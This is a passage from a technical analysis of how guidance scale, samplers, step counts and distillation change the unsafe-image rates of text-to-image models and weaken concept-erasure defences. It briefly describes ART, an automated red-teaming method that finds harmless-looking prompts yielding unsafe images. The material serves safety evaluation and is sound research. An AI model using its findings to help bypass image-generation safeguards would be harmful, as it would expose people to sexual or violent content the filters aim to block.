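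### What one fine-tuned checkpoint can show

Many safety methods work by fine-tuning, and studies often test only one resulting checkpoint (a saved set of weights). A paired test with enough prompts can show that this checkpoint is safer than the original model, which is enough for a developer releasing those exact weights. The test doesn't show what result someone else would get by applying the method again.

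Variation between runs limits what one checkpoint can show about the method. If unsafe rates have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, as in the 0% condition, a single run will usually be within about 4 points of the method's average. Testing more images from the same checkpoint doesn't narrow that range. A drop from 40% to 10% would be strong evidence that the method works, but a drop from 40% to 37% could be luck. At a standard deviation of 0.2 points, close to that of the 1.21% condition, even the smaller drop would be convincing.

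Comparing two fine-tuning methods is harder because both methods' results vary between training runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2 points and each method has one checkpoint, the 95% interval for the difference is at least ±5.5 points. These figures come from models trained from scratch, and fine-tuning could vary more or less. One checkpoint per method isn't enough to estimate this variation. Methods that only change how an existing model generates images, such as Safe Latent Diffusion, avoid the problem because they require no new training.

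Repeating the fine-tuning three times gives a first estimate of the variation, but if the standard deviation is 2 points, the interval for the method's average is still about ±5 points. Five runs reduce it to about ±2.5. The study should report every run, because the best of five would on average look about 2.3 points safer than the method is.

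## How guidance scale changes the rate

Raising the guidance scale, w, can change a model's unsafe rate even when its weights stay the same. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) gives the default for Stable Diffusion 1.4 as 7.5, and Schramowski and colleagues give the typical range as up to 20.

### The formula

At each step, the network predicts the noise in the latent twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance combines the two predictions:

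guided prediction = ε(x) + w × [ε(x, c) − ε(x)].

Here x is the current noisy latent, c is the encoded prompt, ε(x, c) is the prediction with the prompt and ε(x) is the prediction without it. One network can make both predictions because it was trained on a random share of the images without their text. w multiplies the difference in brackets, which is the effect of the prompt.

At a guidance scale of w = 0, the prompt has no effect. At w = 1, the guided value is just the network's prediction with the prompt, and "unguided" below refers to this setting. Above w = 1, the guided value lies beyond both the prediction with the prompt and the one without it. For example, if the predicted noise for one entry of the latent is 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it, the guided value at w = 7.5 is 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40.

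Papers don't all define the guidance scale the same way. *SafeCFG* (Pan, Zha and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula ε(x, c) + η × [ε(x, c) − ε(x)] and calls η the guidance scale. This η equals w − 1, so η = 7.5 corresponds to w = 8.5.

### Guidance as reweighting

The noise predictions are estimates of how the log-probability of a latent changes as the latent changes, up to a negative factor. By Bayes' rule,

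log p(x|c) − log p(x) = log p(c|x) − log p(c).

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so the bracket in the guidance formula points along changes in p(c|x), the probability that image x belongs to prompt c. The model therefore contains an implicit classifier that nobody trained separately. Adding the bracket w − 1 times to the unguided prediction corresponds to drawing images from

p(x|c) × p(c|x)^(w − 1).

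Pan and colleagues derive the same expression in an appendix. It multiplies each image's unguided probability by a factor that is larger when the image matches the prompt better. This factor is raised to the power w − 1, so small differences in match have a large effect on the probability.

Suppose that a prompt gives 20% unsafe images without guidance, and that every unsafe image matches the prompt R times as well as every safe one. The odds of an unsafe image are then

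odds at w = unguided odds × R^(w − 1).

The unguided odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. With R = 1.2 and w = 7.5, the odds become 0.25 × 1.2^6.5 = 0.82, which is a share of 45%.

| Guidance scale (w) | Unsafe share if R = 1.2 | Unsafe share if R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 26% | 14% |
| 7.5 | 45% | 6% |
| 15 | 76% | 1% |

Guidance can therefore raise or lower the unsafe rate. If a prompt asks for blood, the bloodiest pictures match it best, so a higher w should produce more of them. If a prompt asks for a family on a beach and the model occasionally draws someone naked, those pictures probably match the prompt slightly worse than the others, so a higher w should make them rarer.

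A good match here means a good match with the captions in the training data, which may not be what a person would expect. Schramowski and colleagues searched the data behind Stable Diffusion for the 100 images closest to "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90% of them, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. The phrase doesn't mention nudity, but a nude picture may be the better match for a model trained on such data, so guidance could raise the unsafe rate of a harmless-looking prompt too.

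Guidance can change the rates of individual prompts much more than the average over a prompt list. For example, suppose two prompts each give 20% unsafe images without guidance, one with R = 1.2 and one with R = 0.8. At w = 7.5 their shares are 45% and 6%, but the average rises only from 20% to 25%. The within-prompt correlation ρ rises from 0 to about 0.2 because the two prompts now have different rates. A study that measured ρ at a low guidance scale could therefore overestimate how much it gains from extra seeds at a high one.

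Under this formula, guidance doesn't change the rate for prompts that always or never produce unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues tested 256 prompts with 16 seeds, and 40% of the prompts produced both safe and unsafe images, so guidance could change that model's rate considerably. Some of the 57% that produced no unsafe images probably still have a small chance of producing one. With R = 1.2, a 1% chance would rise to about 3% at w = 7.5.

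### Where real samplers depart from the formula

Samplers don't draw exactly from the reweighted distribution. The formula describes the guided prediction at each noise level separately, where guidance reweights the noisy images. This gives a different distribution from reweighting the clean images and then adding noise.

A guided sampler's outputs can vary much less than the reweighted distribution. Suppose an "image" is a single number, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 with the prompt and 2 without it. At w = 7.5, the reweighted distribution has a standard deviation of 0.41. A sampler that adds no noise after the start and takes very small steps gives a standard deviation of 1 / 2^6.5, or 0.011, so its outputs are almost identical.

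In *Signed Rectified Flow*, Liao, Su and colleagues (2026) describe the distributions that guidance actually produces as "poorly understood". They tested guidance on points in a plane, with one set of clusters to aim for and another to avoid. Samples stayed near the unwanted clusters when guidance was held at a low constant strength, and overshot into areas where the wanted distribution has few points when the strength was high. No constant strength reliably separated the wanted distribution from the unwanted one.

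The reweighting formula is best used to judge the likely direction of a change in the unsafe rate. The 45% and 6% in the example are not predictions for any real sampler, and a sampler that concentrates its output this strongly could move a prompt's unsafe rate closer to 0% or 100% than the formula does.

High guidance also affects the quality and variety of images. The guided value of 0.40 in the earlier example lies far outside the two predictions it came from, and over many steps such values can leave the range that the model saw in training. Schramowski and colleagues mention visible artifacts at high guidance scales. When Liao and colleagues raised the guidance on a model that generates pictures of a given class, more of the pictures looked realistic, but the set covered less of the range of real photographs.

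Judges can mislabel damaged images, so the measured rate at very high w could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how well unsafe images match the prompt.

### A sweep on I2P

Few studies have measured the unsafe rate at several guidance scales. The clearest results come from Pan and colleagues, who ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P with 100 DDIM steps at seven scales. They grouped I2P's seven categories into three, used NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for illegal activity and violence, and measured FID on harmless captions. These are the rates without any defence:

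| Guidance scale as printed | Nudity | Illegal activity | Violence | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 29% | 39% | 30.3 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 35% | 43% | 9.3 |
| 3.0 | 53% | 34% | 44% | 9.8 |
| 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 43% | 11.4 |
| 6.0 | 56% | 35% | 44% | 12.9 |
| 7.5 | 61% | 36% | 45% | 14.2 |
| 9.0 | 60% | 37% | 45% | 15.5 |

Scale 0 must be the unguided prediction here, which fits the printed formula. It can't mean w = 0, because the pictures still matched their captions at scale 0.

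Nudity rose more than fivefold. Pan and colleagues don't state how many images they generated per prompt or whether they reused the seeds, but chance can't explain a change this large. Even with only 100 images per setting, the difference between 11% and 61% would be more than eight standard errors. The small drop from 53% to 51%, however, could easily be noise.

The reweighting formula correctly predicts that the rate rises with guidance scale, but it gets the shape of the curve wrong. If all the nudity prompts were alike, a rise from 11% at scale 0 to 61% at 7.5 would imply an R of about 1.4 and a rate of about 25% at scale 3.0. The measured rate at 3.0 was 53%. Most of the increase came by that point, and the curve was almost flat afterward.

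One possible reason is that the prompts differ. The rate for prompts with a high R quickly approaches 100% and levels off, while the rate for those with an R below 1 falls. Another possible reason is image quality. At scale 0 the FID was 30.3, about three times the best value, so NudeNet may have missed bodies that the model drew badly. If so, part of the jump between 0 and 1.5 comes from better detection rather than more nudity in the images. Having people label a few hundred images at each scale would help separate the two effects.

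The average rates for violence and illegal activity hardly changed above a guidance scale of 1.5. Increases for some prompts may have cancelled out decreases for others, or guidance may have had little effect on any of them. Q16's false alarms could also hide a change, since they add flags at every scale. The averages fit all three explanations. Pan and colleagues conclude that ordinary guidance produces more harmful images as the scale rises. This is well supported for nudity but much less so for the other two groups.

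FID was best at a guidance scale of 1.5 and worsened as the scale increased, but two other quality measures kept improving. A score for how attractive the images look rose from 5.79 at scale 0 to 6.28 at scale 9.0, and the Inception Score, which rewards recognizable and varied objects, rose from 22.9 to 42.6. FID also penalizes a lack of variety, which may explain the disagreement. No single scale is best on all three measures, so researchers can't choose a standard scale for safety tests by picking the one with the best image quality.

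### A noisier sweep in ART

*ART* (2024) presents an automatic method for finding harmless-looking prompts that lead to unsafe images. A language model writes a prompt, the image model generates a picture from it, and a second model that can process images suggests how to bring the next prompt closer to a harmful topic. The paper tests Stable Diffusion 1.5 at guidance scales of 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 and 12.5. It also compares six image sizes, from 256 × 256 to 1024 × 1024, at a guidance scale of 7.5.

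Each setting had one run of 255 images, five for each of 51 prompts. A prompt counted as unsafe if any of six judges flagged any of its images. The paper calls the effect of the settings on this any-of-5 rate "very random" and suggests that the effect depends on the model's training data.

The test is too small to distinguish an effect of guidance scale from chance. In the paper's main experiment, about 88% of the self-harm prompts passed the filter for harmless wording, and 62% of those produced an unsafe image. With 45 such prompts per setting, the standard error of each rate is about 7 points. A 10-point gap between two scales is about one standard error of the difference, and the 95% interval for the difference is about ±20 points. Even if guidance had no effect, the highest and lowest of the five rates would differ by 17 points on average.

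The real noise is probably greater, because the method writes new prompts for every setting and each scale was therefore tested on a different list. Each prompt is also a revision of the one before it, so the 51 prompts in a run are not independent. Counting a prompt as a failure if any of its five images is unsafe makes the test even less sensitive. If the probability that each image is unsafe rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the chance of at least one unsafe image in five would rise only from 83% to 92%.

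*ART* also used a negative prompt throughout to improve image quality. The list includes "horror" and "disgusting" as well as entries such as "blurry" and "too many fingers". The image software uses the negative prompt in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so a higher w also pushes the picture further from horror. For gory images, this could cancel part of the effect that the sweep was meant to measure.

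*ART* therefore doesn't contradict the I2P results. On I2P, violence rose by only six points over the whole range of scales, a change too small for *ART* to detect.

No published sweep appears to keep both prompts and seeds fixed and report the unsafe count for each prompt at each scale. Such a study would need only 5,000 images for 1,000 prompts, with one seed per prompt reused at each of five guidance scales. Under the assumptions used earlier for paired comparisons, the difference between two scales would have an interval of about ±2 points, a tenth of the width in *ART*. The per-prompt results would also show whether the unsafe rate rises for some prompts and falls for others when the average is flat.

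### Negative prompts and safety guidance

Many defences work through the guidance formula, so their strength can depend on w. With a negative prompt n in place of the empty prompt, the prediction is

ε(x, n) + w × [ε(x, c) − ε(x, n)],

and the reweighting factor becomes [p(c|x) / p(n|x)]^(w − 1). A picture now gains from matching the prompt and loses from matching the negative prompt, and both effects grow with w. At w = 1 the exponent is zero, so the negative prompt does nothing.

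A defence can also have a weight of its own. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, write negative guidance as

ε(x, c) − λ × [ε(x, n) − ε(x)],

where λ is a fixed number. This divides a picture's probability by p(n|x)^λ. If the software combines this term with ordinary guidance and keeps λ the same, raising w strengthens the prompt but not the defence.

The table compares the two using the earlier example, in which 20% of images are unsafe before guidance and R is 1.2. The assumptions are that unsafe images match the negative prompt twice as well as safe ones and that λ is 2.

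| Guidance scale (w) | No defence | Negative prompt in place of the empty prompt | Separate negative term, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 26% | 8% | 8% |
| 7.5 | 45% | 1% | 17% |
| 12 | 65% | 0.1% | 32% |

The two defences look equally good at w = 3, but the separate term is clearly better at w = 1 and the negative prompt is clearly better at w = 7.5. A comparison at a single guidance scale could therefore favour either defence or neither.

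Schramowski and colleagues put the safety term γ of Safe Latent Diffusion inside the bracket:

ε(x) + w × [ε(x, c) − ε(x) − γ].

The term γ points towards the unwanted concepts, and w multiplies both it and the effect of the prompt. For the latent entry with predictions of 0.10 and 0.14, a γ of 0.03 lowers the guided value from 0.40 to 0.175 at w = 7.5, but only from 0.22 to 0.13 at w = 3. Lowering the guidance scale therefore also weakens the correction. The defence applies γ only after several warm-up steps, to preserve the composition. During those steps only the prompt steers the picture, so w probably also affects how much unsafe content the correction later has to remove.

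Choi and colleagues point out that a fixed strength also distorts pictures in which the unwanted concept never appears, and can still be too weak against adversarial prompts. On P4D, a set of such prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity in 85% of images without a defence and in 34% with a fixed negative prompt. Their method reduced the rate to 3% by estimating at each step how much of the unwanted concept is present and correcting the prediction only when the estimate exceeds a threshold. It also changed harmless pictures less. *Detect-and-Guide* instead locates the unsafe parts of the picture and applies safety guidance only there.

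The effectiveness of a correction that grows with the amount of unsafe content should depend less on w than that of a fixed correction, since it can increase when stronger guidance brings the content back. Confirming this would require testing both at several guidance scales.

### A defence that grows stronger with guidance

Pan and colleagues did run such a test for their defence, SafeCFG, which replaces the empty prompt with the output of a small trained network that processes the user's prompt. For harmless prompts, the training makes this output act like an empty prompt, so guidance works as usual. For harmful prompts, the training aims to reverse the sign of the bracket, so guidance pushes the picture away from the prompt. Reversing the sign divides the probability of an image by p(c|x)^η instead of multiplying it by that factor. In the two-outcome example with R = 1.2, the unsafe share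 at w = 7.5 would be 7% instead of 45%.

SafeCFG's measured benefit depended heavily on the guidance scale. At scale 0, where the guidance term vanishes, SafeCFG had the same rates as the undefended model, 11% for nudity and 39% for violence. It reduced nudity from 31% to 11% at 1.5 and from 61% to 4% at 7.5. It reduced violence by 12 percentage points at 1.5 and by 31 at 7.5. If a paper reported only the results at 7.5, a user who turned the scale down to 1.5 would get more than twice as many violent images as the paper led them to expect.

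The low rates may also somewhat understate how often SafeCFG produces unsafe images. Pan and colleagues took some of their harmful training prompts from I2P, which they also used for testing, and they don't describe keeping the two sets separate. An overlap would make SafeCFG look safer at every scale above 0. The protection disappears at scale 0 because of the formula, whether or not the sets overlap.

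## How sampler, step count and distillation change the rate

The guidance scale changes the prediction at each denoising step. The sampler and step count determine how the program turns these predictions into a finished image, and they can also change the unsafe rate while the weights stay the same. Few-step distillation reduces the number of steps but produces a model with new weights.

### Following a curve in straight steps

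Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX predict a velocity. In their training, as Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, explain, a noisy latent is a mixture of a picture and pure noise:

latent at time t = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise.

Many pairs of picture and noise can give the same mixture. The velocity is the average of (noise − picture) over all of them. Sampling starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the velocity back to t = 0. The exact path is a curve, and Euler's method approximates it with straight pieces:

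next latent = latent − h × velocity,

where h is the length of the step. If the paths were perfectly straight, one step would be enough. They bend because the average changes as the noise clears and fewer pictures remain possible.

A toy model shows how this affects an unsafe rate. Suppose each "picture" is a single number, −1 if safe and +1 if unsafe, and 30% of the training pictures are unsafe. At t = 1 the latent contains no information about the picture, so the velocity points towards the average picture, which is −0.4. A single Euler step therefore turns every starting noise into −0.4, a blend of safe and unsafe. With more steps, the results separate towards −1 and +1. In the table, every result above zero counts as unsafe, and all steps have equal length.

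| Euler steps | Starting noise needed for an unsafe result | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none is enough | 0% |
| 2 | above 0.82 | 20.5% |
| 4 | above 0.63 | 26.4% |
| 8 | above 0.57 | 28.4% |
| no limit | above 0.52 | 30% |

The unsafe share depends on the step count, even though the model is the same in every row. A starting noise of 0.6 gives a safe picture with four steps and an unsafe one with eight, so changing the step count can change the label for the same seed. If 70% of the training pictures were unsafe, the error would go the other way, and two steps would give 79.5% instead of 70%. Real latents have many thousands of dimensions, so we can't use the toy model to predict whether fewer steps make a real generator more or less safe.

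### Why another sampler gives another picture

Euler's method and DDIM are deterministic, meaning they make no random choices after the starting noise is fixed. More elaborate deterministic samplers reduce the error of each step. Heun's method, for example, takes a trial step, then repeats the step using the average of the velocities at its start and end. This requires about two network predictions per step, so 25 Heun steps take about as much computation as 50 Euler steps.

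Starting from the same seed, two deterministic samplers that solve the same equation get closer to the same picture as the step count rises. With few steps, their errors can differ enough to produce different pictures. Other samplers remove more noise than necessary at each step and add some fresh noise back. Their pictures also depend on this added noise, so they don't approach the deterministic picture however many steps they take.

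Samplers with and without added noise can have different unsafe rates. Without guidance, both would draw from the same distribution of pictures if predictions were perfect and there were very many steps, though the same seed would give a different picture with each. In practice, predictions are imperfect and steps are limited. With guidance, the rates can differ even after many steps, because the guided prediction doesn't describe the noisy versions of any single set of pictures.

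### A test with seven samplers

Few tests change only the sampler on safety prompts. *Concept Corrector* (2025), which proposes a defence against unwanted content in Stable Diffusion 2.1, includes one as a side result. The paper tested the defence with six samplers besides its usual DDIM, and reported the nudity rate with the defence and the change from the undefended model. Adding the two gives undefended rates of 36% to 38% for five of the samplers and 43% for SDE-DPM++, which adds fresh noise during sampling. The undefended rate for DDIM, from the paper's main results, is 61.5%.

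The differences among the six samplers are small enough to be due to chance. All the rates are multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with each sampler generating two images for each of 100 prompts. With that many images, the margin of error for the difference between two samplers is about ±7 percentage points if ρ, the correlation between images from the same prompt, is 0.5.

The gap of about 20 points between DDIM and the others is too large for that explanation, but the sampler may not be the cause. The researchers chose the I2P prompts that led Stable Diffusion 2.1 to produce the images with the highest detector scores. If they made these images with DDIM and counted them again in the 61.5%, the DDIM rate includes the chance results that got the prompts selected. Other samplers would then give rates closer to the prompts' usual ones. A true sampler effect of this size would also be surprising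 at 50 steps, where most of these samplers should be close to the same solution.

*Concept Corrector* also varied the number of DDIM steps from 10 to 1,000, but reported only the rates with the defense applied. These ranged from 2.5% to 4.0% with no trend, a difference of three images if each rate is based on 200 images.

### Fewer steps with the same weights

Ziv and Sharif provide much better evidence on step count. They used Euler's method for all their models and generated five images for each of their 1,000 nudity prompts. They used two judges, NudeNet and SD-Checker. NudeNet counted an image as unsafe if it detected exposed buttocks, female breasts, genitals or anus with a confidence of at least 0.2. The tables also give an any-of-5 rate for each judge, marked @5.

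They then ran two models and a defended version of each with fewer steps. EraseAnything, like ESD, is a defence that fine-tunes the model.

| Model | Steps | NudeNet | NudeNet@5 | SD-Checker | SD-Checker@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% |
| | 16 | 24.9% | 53.9% | 55.7% | 83.7% |
| FLUX Dev | 50 | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| | 16 | 28.1% | 58.9% | 61.2% | 84.2% |
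| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with ESD | 28 | 8.2% | 26.5% | 38.9% | 71.9% |
| | 16 | 8.6% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| FLUX Dev with EraseAnything | 50 | 8.2% | 25.5% | 45.5% | 76.3% |
| | 16 | 10.0% | 30.8% | 48.6% | 78.2% |

The rate rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons, though the comparisons are not independent because each set of images appears in four columns. Most of the increases are small. For a fixed list of prompts with fresh seeds, the margin of error on a NudeNet difference is about ±1.4 points for the undefended models and ±1 point for the defended ones. FLUX Dev's increase of 2.5 points and its defended version's increase of 1.8 exceed these margins. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large may be equally safe at 16 and 28 steps, because its increases of 0.6 and 0.4 points are within the margins.

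The effect also appears in a test with a single prompt, which asked for an erotic photo of a woman. Ziv and Sharif generated pictures from the same 200 seeds at every step count and used CLIP to measure each picture's similarity to the word "nudity". For FLUX Dev, the average similarity rose from 0.239 at 50 steps to 0.261 at eight. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a few-step model, it rose from 0.231 at eight steps to 0.248 at one. These scores don't show how many more pictures contained nudity.

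The lowest step counts also reduce image quality. HPSv2, a score trained on people's preferences between images, falls from 0.287 to 0.255 when Turbo takes one step instead of four. Part of the change in similarity at one step could reflect this drop in quality. Ziv and Sharif chose 16 steps for the larger test because the full-step models still produce coherent images at that setting, so poor image quality is a less likely explanation for changes there.

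On prompts about violence, with Q16 as the judge, the rate rose from 62.3% to 64.2% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 54.6% to 55.5% for FLUX Dev. Ziv and Sharif conclude that step count is a hidden influence on safety. Fewer steps fairly consistently produced more nudity or violence, but the paper doesn't establish why.

### How distillation makes a few-step model

An ordinary model produces poor pictures in four steps because each step follows a velocity that is correct only at the start of the step. Distillation trains a student model to reach in one long step roughly the point that the original model, the teacher, would reach in many short ones. The student usually starts as a copy of the teacher.

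Adversarial distillation trains the student to match the teacher and also to produce pictures that a discriminator classifies as target pictures. The discriminator is a second network, trained to tell the student's pictures from the target pictures. Its signal pushes the student towards sharp, realistic pictures instead of blurred averages. Stability AI used this method to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Black Forest Labs made FLUX Schnell with a variant that works with latents instead of finished pictures and trains on images the teacher generated. It hasn't disclosed which model was the teacher.

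Consistency distillation uses a simpler rule, training the student to end one long step where two shorter steps would end. SCFM, the version Ziv and Sharif used, calculates some of the two-step targets with the unchanged teacher and others with a recent copy of the student. Its training takes less compute and keeps the student closer to the teacher.

MeanFlow, another few-step method, trains a model to predict the average velocity over a whole interval. In the toy model above, the average velocity from t = 1 to t = 0 is the starting noise minus the picture at the end of the exact path. A model that learned this velocity perfectly would reach the right picture in one step, and the unsafe share would be 30%. So a low step count need not change the rate if the student copies the teacher's paths exactly.

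Distillation can also build guidance into the student's weights. The teacher's targets already include guidance, so the student learns

student's prediction with the prompt ≈ teacher's guided prediction at guidance scale w.

At each step, the trained student makes only one prediction, which uses the prompt. For Turbo and Schnell, the guidance scale w is fixed at the value used in training, which the developers haven't published. Users can't lower it, and a negative prompt has no effect in this setup because it would replace a prediction made without the prompt, which the student doesn't make. FLUX Dev and its SCFM student, by contrast, take w as an input.

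### Students compared with their teachers

Ziv and Sharif compared two students with their teachers. Turbo already existed, but FLUX Schnell's teacher is undisclosed, so they trained their own FLUX student from FLUX Dev with SCFM. These are the rates on the 1,000 nudity prompts, with FLUX Schnell added for reference:

| Model | Steps | NudeNet | NudeNet@5 | SD-Checker | SD-Checker@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
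| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (teacher) | 28 | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo (student) | 4 | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 50 | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 4 | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 90.2% |
| FLUX Schnell (teacher unknown) | 4 | 23.5% | 51.9% | 56.2% | 80.2% |

Both students have higher unsafe rates than their teachers on all four measures. The NudeNet differences are 8.0 and 7.2 points, with margins of error of about ±3 points even without allowing for the shared prompts, so chance in the choice of prompts and seeds can't explain them.

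NudeNet's labels are also more strongly correlated across Turbo's images than across Large's. A beta-binomial model fitted to the two NudeNet rates gives a ρ of 0.36 for Large and 0.46 for Turbo. If Turbo had Large's ρ, its per-image rate of 32.3% would give an any-of-5 rate of about 64% instead of 58.7%. This is consistent with the concern that few-step models produce less varied images, but ρ barely differs for the FLUX pair, at 0.34 and 0.37.

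Switching from Large to Turbo raised the NudeNet rate by 8.0 points, while cutting Large from 28 steps to 16 raised it by 0.6. For FLUX, the increases were 7.2 and 2.5 points. Most of the gap between teacher and student therefore remains when the teacher runs at 16 steps. The student runs at four steps and also has new weights, and we can't tell from these results how much each contributes. Running the teacher at four steps wouldn't separate the two effects either, because its images would be too poor for a fair comparison.

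The guidance scale may also account for part of the 7.2-point difference between FLUX Dev and its student. FLUX Dev ran at a scale of 3.5 and the student at 5, which is within the range recommended for SCFM, and a higher scale raised the nudity rate of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Running FLUX Dev at 5 would test this. Guidance may also affect the comparison between Large and Turbo, since Large ran at 3.5 and Turbo's built-in scale is unknown.

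Unsafe training images are a less likely cause for the FLUX student, because Ziv and Sharif trained it on LAION-Pop, a collection of popular web images, after removing those with a raised score for sexual content. But they trained only one such student, and another training run could give a somewhat different rate.

FLUX Schnell, a few-step model, had a lower unsafe rate than FLUX Dev on all four measures. Ziv and Sharif left Schnell out of their main comparison because FLUX Dev may not be its teacher. That is reasonable for a claim about the effect of distillation, but for someone choosing between the two models, Schnell was still slightly safer on these prompts.

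### Other comparisons of few-step models

Results for an older model family agree with those of Ziv and Sharif. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 image generators with 1,787 prompts on subjects such as violence, hate and sexual content, using a judge the team trained on human labels. Stable Diffusion XL had an unsafe rate of 17.4%, while two models distilled from it, SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-Lightning, had rates of 48.9% and 38.3%.

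However, Stable Diffusion XL was by far the safest model in the test. The other 14 all had rates between 36% and 64%, so the two students were about as unsafe as most generators. Distillation may have removed whatever made Stable Diffusion XL unusually safe, or its low rate may partly reflect the settings used for it. The students also differ from Stable Diffusion XL in weights, step count and guidance, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each.

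Choi and Yoon tested two models, FLUX.1-lite with eight steps and a MeanFlow version of FLUX with four. On 79 adversarial nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet flagged 64.6% of images from the eight-step model and 70.9% from the four-step one. On 400 prompts from another adversarial set, MMA-Diffusion, it flagged 66.5% from the eight-step model and 41.7% from the four-step one. The first difference is only five images and could be chance, but the second is too large to be chance. Both models are few-step, distilled versions of FLUX, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. It does show that a model with fewer steps isn't always less safe.

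Ziv and Sharif also ran their few-step models on I2P. NudeNet flagged 4.5% of the images from Turbo, 4.3% from FLUX Schnell and 6.3% from the SCFM student. The any-of-5 rates were 10.6%, 11.3% and 16.3%, respectively. Turbo's rate was about seven times as high on the explicit prompts as on I2P. The appendix gives no I2P rates for the teachers, so it is unclear whether the gap between teachers and students also exists on these milder prompts.

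For violence, Q16 flagged 62.3% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 56.4% of those from its student, Turbo. For FLUX, the teacher had the lower rate, 54.6% against 59.7% for the student. These figures come from two separate tables, and Ziv and Sharif don't compare them. Their conclusion that students are less safe is well supported for nudity, but for violence it holds in only one of the two pairs.

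### Why defences work less well on students

Ziv and Sharif applied three existing defences to each teacher and student. The table shows the NudeNet rates, with the reduction relative to the undefended model in brackets.

| Defence | Large (teacher) | Turbo (student) | FLUX Dev (teacher) | FLUX SCFM (student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% (−66%) | 15.0% (−53%) | 5.7% (−78%) | 8.4% (−74%) |
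| EraseAnything | 14.8% (−39%) | 29.9% (−7%) | 8.2% (−68%) | 16.3% (−50%) |
| UCE | 18.5% (−24%) | 22.5% (−30%) | 21.1% (−18%) | 27.8% (−15%) |

Every defended student has a higher unsafe rate than its defended teacher. Part of this gap existed before the defence, so the relative reduction in the rate is a better measure of how well each defence works. This reduction is smaller for the student in five of six cases, the exception being UCE, which had a slightly larger relative effect on Turbo than on Large. The biggest failure is EraseAnything on Turbo, where almost all of the nudity remained.

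The researchers also tried two other ways to add EraseAnything. One was to defend FLUX Dev before distilling it. The other was to train the defence as a small add-on to the teacher's weights, then attach it to the student. Neither student was as safe as the defended teacher, but the one with the transferred add-on came closest. This suggests that few-step models can learn to avoid a concept, and that the difficulty is in training the defence directly on the student.

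Ziv and Sharif found that SCFM training and ESD change the weights in almost unrelated directions. Their average cosine similarity was never more than 0.016 from zero, where −1 would mean direct opposition. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that speed and safety require opposite changes to the weights, but they measured it only in the first eighth of SCFM training and not for adversarial distillation.

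The first of two other proposed reasons is that some students react more strongly to small changes. Slightly altering the latent changed Turbo's predicted velocity 1.8 times as much as Large's, and altering the weights changed it 2.3 times as much. For FLUX Schnell compared with FLUX Dev, both factors were above four. A fine-tuning step that works on the teacher may therefore disturb such a student too much. But the SCFM student was about as stable as its teacher, and EraseAnything still worked less well on it, so sensitivity can't be the whole explanation.

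The second proposed reason is that the direction ESD uses to define the concept is unreliable in a student with built-in guidance. ESD finds this direction by comparing the model's prediction for the word "nudity" with its prediction for an empty prompt, then trains the model to move the opposite way. In such a student, the first prediction already includes guidance, and the student's training never directly shaped the second. The cosine similarity between the student's direction and the teacher's was only 0.30 for Turbo, compared with 0.64 for the SCFM student. For FLUX Schnell, measured against FLUX Dev, it was 0.07.

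Raising FLUX Dev's guidance scale from 1 to 3.5 also increased the length of this difference 3.6 times. But training the EraseAnything defence at a scale of 1 made it worse, raising the NudeNet rate from 8.2% to 13.8% on FLUX Dev and from 16.3% to 26.3% on its student. This suggests that this increase isn't the main problem. Ziv and Sharif therefore describe their analysis as diagnostic and don't claim a full causal explanation.

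The paper's own defence, DICE, avoids training mainly on very noisy latents, where the concept direction is most distorted, and penalises departures from the original student's predictions. It lowered the NudeNet rate to 3.2% on Turbo, 4.6% on FLUX Schnell and 5.3% on the SCFM student, with little loss of image quality. Its advantage was less consistent on I2P, where ESD had slightly lower rates than DICE on the SCFM student under both judges, although the paper describes the order of the methods as unchanged. EraseAnything raised Turbo's SD-Checker rate on I2P from 14.0% to 16.4%.

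Defences that steer the picture during sampling work less well with few steps, because they usually make a small correction at each step and rely on many corrections adding up. In a one-dimensional example from Choi and Yoon, such steering leads most paths to a safe result with 20 steps but leaves many at unsafe results with two. Stronger corrections can compensate, but they tend to damage the picture.

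The first sampling steps affect the rate most. Choi and Yoon developed a defence that adjusts the velocity directly. On the eight-step model, it reduced the Ring-A-Bell nudity rate from 64.6% to 26.6%, but only to 58.2% when it skipped the first step. A four-step model covers much of its path in the first step, so it leaves fewer early chances for a correction than a many-step model does.

### Large against Turbo in two studies

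*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* found the opposite order for Stable Diffusion 3.5. On its 30 long prompts, Turbo had a lower unsafe rate than Large. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Ziv and Sharif | *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000, sexually explicit | 30, on sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content |
| Images per prompt | 5 | 10 |
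| Judge | NudeNet | OpenAI's moderation tool |
| Settings for Large | 28 steps, guidance scale 3.5 | not stated |
| Settings for Turbo | 4 steps | not stated |
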